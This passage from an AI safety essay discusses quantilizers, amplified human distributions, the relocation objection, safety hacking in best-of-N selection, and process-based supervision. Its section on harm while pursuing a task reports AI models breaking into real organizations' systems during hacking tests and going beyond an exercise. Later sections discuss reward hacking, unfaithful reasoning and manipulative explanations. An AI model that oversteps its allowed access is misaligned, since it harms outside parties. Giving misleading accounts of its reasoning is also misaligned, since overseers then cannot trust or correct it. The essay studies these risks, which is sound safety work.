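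Favoring likely texts would make most strange plans even rarer, which might seem safer, but it could also favor very short or repetitive texts that people seldom write. Any particular long text has a tiny probability, so one of these can be more likely than every thoughtful answer. This didn't happen in Karan and Du's experiments, where the average answer on MATH500 grew from 600 to 679 tokens. The possibility is still one more reason not to treat a high probability under a model as proof that a person would act that way.

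The success rate also depends on the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a large base model, finds that the worked examples in a prompt can change scores substantially. Longer examples generally helped on MATH500. On harder problems, the developers drew many samples without worked examples, because examples can restrict how long a model reasons. Two other recent base models could solve difficult tasks this way, but few of their samples succeeded.

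An estimate of s therefore depends on both the source and the questions put to it, and a designer should try better questions before concluding that a human source almost never solves a task. The report also mentions a reasoning stage in the model's training, so a modern base model may have been trained to solve problems, which would make it an imperfect stand-in for a distribution of things people would write.

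### Two very long proofs

AI systems can do much more when they can divide up a task and check every part, as machine-checked mathematics shows. In the programming language Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify each logical step. Translating a published proof into this form, called formalization, is slow because mathematicians leave out many steps that their readers can fill in.

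According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalization, 13 million lines of Lean that one researcher and dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The programmers in Ought's relay had a similar problem with their ten-page documents. Moving the agents to a platform called Prove2Me solved their problem. The platform keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements from which it would follow. Any agent can split a statement or look up which unproved statements are ready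 for work. Each statement has its own file, so an agent can work on one without reading the rest.

Anthropic then ran a second experiment without the platform or a researcher's guidance. One lead agent and 999 helpers had a shared database, ordinary programming tools and 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. They finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. That is up to 28,700 hours of agent time, or about 3.3 years. The comparison with the first project isn't quite fair, because the team started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the earlier agents had proved.

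Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the other, even larger project, which formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the resulting formalization has 43.1 million lines.

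According to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project contains 2.05 million declarations, which are separate definitions, theorems and other named items. Suppose that an agent writes each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time and that nobody checks the results. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is

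0.999^2,050,000 ≈ 10⁻⁸⁹¹.

With a checker, the agents can find a faulty step and try again, as the amplified person does in the 40-step plan. Lean is a much stricter checker than a vote among samples, because it rejects a mistake even when every agent makes it.

It also caught human mistakes. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team used a different argument. A perfect imitation of the original mathematicians would have reproduced the faulty argument. The improvement came from checking whether each step was valid, which provided information that the human record didn't contain.

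These projects are good evidence that many workers with small tasks can finish something that none of them could do in one attempt. They are weaker evidence that copies of a person could do the same on an open problem. Both teams had a complete human proof to follow, so they didn't have to find the hard ideas or put them in order. Axiom's staff also gave the agents an initial blueprint and directed their work, although the project did produce one new result in group theory.

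The agents were Claude models, which Anthropic trains partly with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that a model trained only to predict human work could have written the proofs. If Byrnes is right about the limits of imitation, the agents may have needed the extra training to write them.

Most tasks also lack a checker like Lean, which can verify that a proof establishes its theorem. Even with Lean, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. No program can verify that a policy will reduce poverty or that a change to a power grid has no dangerous side effects, so designers have to rely on human judgment or a learned score. Strong selection can then favor plans that merely look good.

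### Harm while pursuing a task

Lean checks only the finished proof, not what the agents did to produce it. Martin and colleagues therefore used other safeguards in the experiment with 1,000 agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. One system checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

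Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of hacking ability earlier that year. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

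The mistaken instructions partly excuse the models, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may see no harm in breaking into a computer. But Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written before the company disclosed the fourth incident, attributed the incidents known at the time partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A test that recorded only whether the models completed their assignments would have missed this, because it would have measured what the discussion of base distributions calls s and ignored c.

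After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is less than one per 100 million transcripts, but the low rate is not impressive because the models usually had no opportunity to do such harm.

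They usually hadn't. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the same company, internet access during a hacking exercise, again without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. These actions weren't catastrophes, and a rate from one hacking exercise doesn't carry over to other work. But the gap between the two figures shows how misleading a safety record can be when most of it comes from situations with little chance to do harm. Ordinary people's record is weak evidence about amplified people for the same reason.

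## Whether amplification only moves the optimization elsewhere

Drawing a thousand answers to find one good one takes a lot of computation. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, assuming a world where safety is already solved, suggested training a student model on the filtered answers. The student would give a good answer on its first try, so a designer could use it as a base distribution with q = 1, and selection would appear to add no risk under the bound c/q. But the student imitates the best thousandth of the old distribution, so it may cause catastrophes up to a thousand times as often as the old distribution does. The bound doesn't include this increase because the selection now happens in the training data instead of the quantilizer.

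According to the relocation objection, every amplified distribution is like this student:

1. Hard tasks require strong selection among possible plans.
2. If solutions are common under A, that selection happened while someone was building A.
3. Strong selection is what makes a quantilizer with a small q dangerous.
4. The danger is therefore still there, and the guarantee doesn't cover it, because the guarantee takes A's catastrophe probability as given.

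Demski and Garrabrant describe the same pattern in *Embedded Agency*. They write that much practical optimization works by finding something that can search for a solution instead of finding the solution directly. They also note that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it builds new agents. Amplified people might have no such reason either, and could build a plain maximizer to do the task.

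### What makes a task hard

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) argues that plans for hard tasks are dangerous in themselves, whatever kind of agent comes up with them. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast software emulations of human brains. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because success usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats.

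Commenters on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that the argument depends on the distribution. One can describe any way of making plans as random sampling with some bias, so an argument for disaster has to specify the bias and explain how it differs from the human one. Another commenter didn't see why lethal plans would make up most of even Bensinger's distribution if the only condition is that the plan succeeds.

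Bensinger agrees that human plans differ from random ones, and gives the example of plans made by a civilization of people like the mathematician John von Neumann. Bensinger calls for machinery that samples from a much narrower space of plans, still powerful enough to succeed but far less dangerous, which is essentially what an amplified distribution is supposed to provide. But Bensinger doubts that current machine learning will produce one, even by imitating humans, because most ways of imitating people well don't involve being anything like a person.

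Hard tasks require something that favors rare solutions, but it doesn't have to be a search through finished plans. Chess programs regularly find strong moves that are hard for people to find, without endangering anyone.

### A maximizer that can use only a few bits

A post on an online forum makes the objection more precise by measuring selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore selects with n bits. According to the post, this quantilizer performs about as well, on any goal, as a maximizer that has only n bits to specify what should be done. One of them may need k extra bits to match the other, but k doesn't depend on n.

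The argument assumes a base distribution that favors simple strategies, so that any strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of at least 2^−(n+k). The best strategy that the maximizer can describe in n bits, together with all better strategies, then has at least this probability. The top 2^−(n+k) of the distribution therefore contains nothing worse than the maximizer's strategy, and a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+k) does at least as well as the maximizer.

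The other direction uses a short program that prints an endless list of random samples from the base distribution. About one sample in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such sample probably appears within a few times 2ⁿ entries. Specifying its position takes about n bits, and the program takes a few more. A maximizer with n + k bits can therefore use the instruction "carry out entry number m", and its best instruction is at least as good as a typical choice by the quantilizer.

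A reply to the post applies this to a robot that people control with a joystick. If they make coffee successfully half the time, a quantilizer with q = 1/4 should do better than they do. This quantilizer is roughly equivalent to an imitation of the people plus a superintelligence that can choose only two bits of the imitation's random seed. If the base distribution were random motor commands, the robot would almost always twitch on the floor, and the superintelligence would have to choose a very large number of bits to get any coffee.

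The result compares only how well a quantilizer and a maximizer with restricted output achieve their goal, so it doesn't establish the original post's conclusion that quantilizers are a failure. The post reached that conclusion because MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and wasn't satisfied with it. A plan can be easy to describe even if people would almost never adopt it, like the earlier plan to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. If such a plan has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the human base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁴⁰ chooses it with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰, while a maximizer that can write any 40-bit instruction might choose it every time. To get similar protection, the maximizer would have to pick from a list of random human samples.

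The extra bits also matter much more for harm than for performance. If k is 10, the bound on catastrophe changes by a factor of 1,024. When c is 10⁻¹², the bound is about one in a thousand at q = 2⁻³⁰ and useless at q = 2⁻⁴⁰.

### Where the forty bits come from

In the 40-step example, checking each step raised the success probability from 2⁻⁴⁰ to nearly 1, a factor of about a trillion. A quantilizer needs about 40 bits of selection to succeed with the ordinary source and almost none with the amplified one, so roughly 40 bits have moved into A. The relocation objection is therefore correct as a claim about performance.

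However, the designers got A by giving the person one instruction, to check each step and retry the ones that failed, rather than by searching through a trillion possible sources. The same instruction would work for a task with a different solution, and for a plan with a thousand steps it would supply about a thousand bits. The instruction therefore can't contain the solution. The information comes from the checks, each of which rules out the half of attempts that fail.

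Information can also come from what people already know. A stranger guessing once has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of opening a safe with 40 two-way switches, while the owner, who knows the setting, opens it immediately. The owner's knowledge gives 40 bits of improvement without anyone trying a trillion settings. Similarly, a mathematics student can learn in an afternoon what took others centuries to find. The people who found it did select among ideas, but largely by checking whether the ideas were true.

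Counting bits therefore measures how much more likely the solutions have become, but not what else has become more likely. Two processes can supply the same 40 bits and allow very different amounts of harm.

### Selection against a flawed score

Strong selection is fairly harmless if the test is exact. AlphaGo repeatedly trained on the results of its own search, and in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky attributes its alignment to the precise formal measure of success at the end of that search. The proof checker Lean provides such a measure in mathematics.

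The small-q quantilizer is dangerous because it selects on a score that may be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats strong optimization of an imperfect score as a risk in its own right, because it can turn small errors into systematic exploitation. It also warns that weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable score, and that a better-designed score can't withstand excessive optimization. Designers therefore need to know both how strongly the process inside A selects and what it selects for.

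Human deliberation often works differently from a search for the highest score. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argues that a thoughtful agent would refuse to generate every possible plan and pick the one it rates highest. It would foresee that the winning plan would be one that fools its own judgment, which would harm its interests. Similarly, a careful investor becomes suspicious when offered impossibly high returns.

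This is the best reply to the claim that all strong selection is dangerous, but whether it holds depends on the person. Considering only three plans isn't safe if a bad process produced all three. Someone with slightly wrong values can pursue them sincerely, without fooling anyone. Amplified people could also run the kind of huge search that a thoughtful person should avoid, like the one in the earlier example, where Bob adopts the highest-rated of a million plans.

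Amplification may therefore still be useful despite the relocation objection, but a larger q isn't enough to claim an improvement. Designers also have to explain what made the solutions common.

### Whether a trusted source still needs a quantilizer

A designer who can give that explanation may no longer need a quantilizer. Jermyn argued that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the generative model underneath it to the extent that it is more powerful, and vice versa. If A is trustworthy and succeeds 96 percent of the time, the designer can carry out a single sample from it, and perfect quantilizing would raise the success rate by only four percentage points.

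A quantilizer can't make an untrustworthy A trustworthy. Its bound is c_A/q, which is useful only if there is reason to believe that c_A is small. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes what happens when selection starts from a contaminated source. Their system draws N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an unsafe answer that the safety model accepted.

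Suppose 1 percent of draws are unsafe, get past the safety model and score higher than any safe answer can. The system returns one of them whenever at least one is among the draws, which has a probability of

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

This is about 63 percent for 100 draws and 99 percent for 500. A better safety model only delays the problem. Wachi and colleagues construct a case where the average errors of both learned models can be made arbitrarily small, but enough draws still make an unsafe answer almost certain. In their experiments with language models, unsafe answers became more likely to outrank every safe one as the number of draws grew, and this caused most of the increase in safety hacking.

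Staying close to the source limits the damage. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that the safety model accepts, and let C be the average likelihood ratio of the answers that the system returns, compared with random accepted answers. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

This bound doesn't grow with the number of draws as long as C stays fixed. For a quantilizer, C is 1/q. With κ at 1 percent and q at 1/2, the bound is about 11 percent, while the quantilizer's own bound, κ/q, is 2 percent. The quantilizer's bound is tighter because it limits every likelihood ratio, not just the average. If C is 1, the system just samples from the accepted answers, and the risk is exactly κ. Mild selection can therefore keep contamination from growing much, but it can't remove the initial contamination.

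Strong selection can be safer than mild selection if the learned reward ranks unsafe answers low, because selecting harder then removes more of them.

### One success in a hundred

The quantilizer is most useful when A is very safe but still fails most of the time. In the best case in the earlier table, A succeeds once in a hundred samples and causes a catastrophe once in a hundred million, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a catastrophe with probability at most one in a million. A single sample from A would probably fail. This fits a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizers are meant for cases where the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering.

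The designers could also amplify A further, until a single sample usually succeeds. Whether they should depends on how much this raises the risk of catastrophe. If the extra amplification makes catastrophes a thousand times likelier, one sample from the new source has a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the quantilizer's bound. If it makes them only ten times likelier, the risk is one in ten million, and amplifying is better. In general, halving q can double the chance of success and at most doubles the chance of catastrophe. Designers should therefore keep amplifying as long as each doubling of the chance of success less than doubles the risk, and then use the quantilizer for any further improvement.

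That rule assumes that they know c_A at each stage, which is difficult for a source with no safety record.

The risk also depends on when the sampling stops. If a reliable test can recognize success, the system can stop at the first answer that passes, after about 100 draws on average, and the chance of catastrophe is at most 100 times c_A. If it instead draws 10,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the bound rises to 10,000 times c_A. About a hundred of those answers will pass the test, so the extra draws only let the system choose among successful answers based on small differences in score.

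### Judging how the work was done

Moving the optimization could be progress if people can observe it where it ends up. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes (optimizing a system for how well its results turn out) from supervising process (judging whether each piece of work is the right thing to do). Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists can't observe the age of the first stone tools, but they can check the reasoning that dates the sediment around them.

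This kind of trust doesn't require a long record of successes, which amplified people lack. Ought gives two reasons to prefer it. It works for long projects whose results nobody can observe in time, such as policies with effects decades later. It also gives a system no outcome measure to game. To use it, someone has to divide a long task into short ones that make sense separately. Someone reviewing whether iron supplements help a particular person, for example, might clarify the question, find studies, check each for bias and for whether its subjects resemble that person, and then combine those that remain.

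Supervising a model's process doesn't always reduce its performance. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, models that received feedback on each step of their solutions did significantly better than those that received it only on the final answer, even when the researchers scored only the answers.

However, there is a strong incentive to optimize for outcomes. Ought concedes that training all the parts together could almost always raise any single measure of performance, but the parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But its developers trained all the components together to predict rewarding actions, so that component may not represent the game in any way people can understand. Similarly, designers who keep adjusting A to raise its success rate could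 make an understandable process opaque, and the relocation objection would then fully apply.

Byrnes raises a deeper problem in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. In the version he examines, an AI thinks in isolation and prints its proposed next step, and people judge the printout. The AI might brainstorm for five hours and then propose sending one email. Byrnes describes this as a plan to reward good printouts, combined with a hope that nothing else important happened during the five hours. He thinks this training avoids directly rewarding an AI for seizing power in the real world, but he expects the AI's explanations to become subtly manipulative, or false where people can't check them. If designers allow only a little hidden thinking between printouts, he worries less about treachery but is more doubtful that the AI can do anything very useful.

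Research on language models that write out their reasoning gives some support to this concern. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct final answers can raise accuracy without producing reasoning that determines the answer or is enough to verify it. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning into a model's work to test whether the model responds coherently, and finds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. Training similar to reinforcement learning can make the reasoning less faithful. Even faithful reasoning may be hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning can look coherent at every step and still skip something crucial that only a stronger model could fill in.

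These problems may be fixable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports improvements from training on a small set of expert reasoning and from rewarding the two missing properties directly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats unfaithful reasoning as a problem to work on, not a reason to stop evaluating the process. It recommends testing whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, for instance by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

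### A research team and an opaque model

Two sources might each produce a working design for a power grid's control software once in a hundred attempts. One is a team of engineers who keep their notes, tests, objections and reasons for each decision. The other is a model that outputs a finished design, and its developers rewarded it only for how its designs performed in a simulator. A quantilizer needs the same q for either source, so counting bits of optimization can't distinguish them.

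Reviewers can find out more about why the engineers made a design choice than about why the model did. If the engineers leave out a backup switch, reviewers can look up their reason and check it. The model may leave out the switch because the simulator never tests for the failure it prevents. The engineers could make the same mistake, but their notes would show which failures they had considered.

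Suppose one design in a million from either source would be catastrophic, so the bound for a quantilizer that always succeeds is one in ten thousand. Reviewers who read the team's records reject 99 percent of the catastrophic designs and, because they are cautious, half of the good ones. The bound becomes

(10⁻⁶ × 0.01)/(10⁻² × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Reviewers see only the model's finished designs. If they catch half of the catastrophic ones and reject none of the good ones, the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times worse. Being able to inspect the work lowers the ratio of catastrophe to success, which selecting harder with the same score can't do.

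The 99 percent figure has to hold for the designs that the team submits. If the engineers write a million drafts and submit the ones that reviewers are most likely to approve, the catastrophic designs that remain will be the ones that reviewers miss. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can reliably judge proposals that have been heavily optimized to look good to that person. The reviewers also have to judge the whole design, not only each decision.

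The model could write notes as tidy as the team's, but reviewers couldn't assume that the notes explain the design. The notes are more trustworthy if the work depends on them. In a relay like Ought's, where each person starts with only what the last one wrote, nobody can carry an unwritten plan from one turn to the next. A designer could set up an imitation model the same way, using a fresh copy for each turn and having reviewers read the notes passed between copies. Shorter turns limit hidden reasoning but may not allow enough time to solve the problem.
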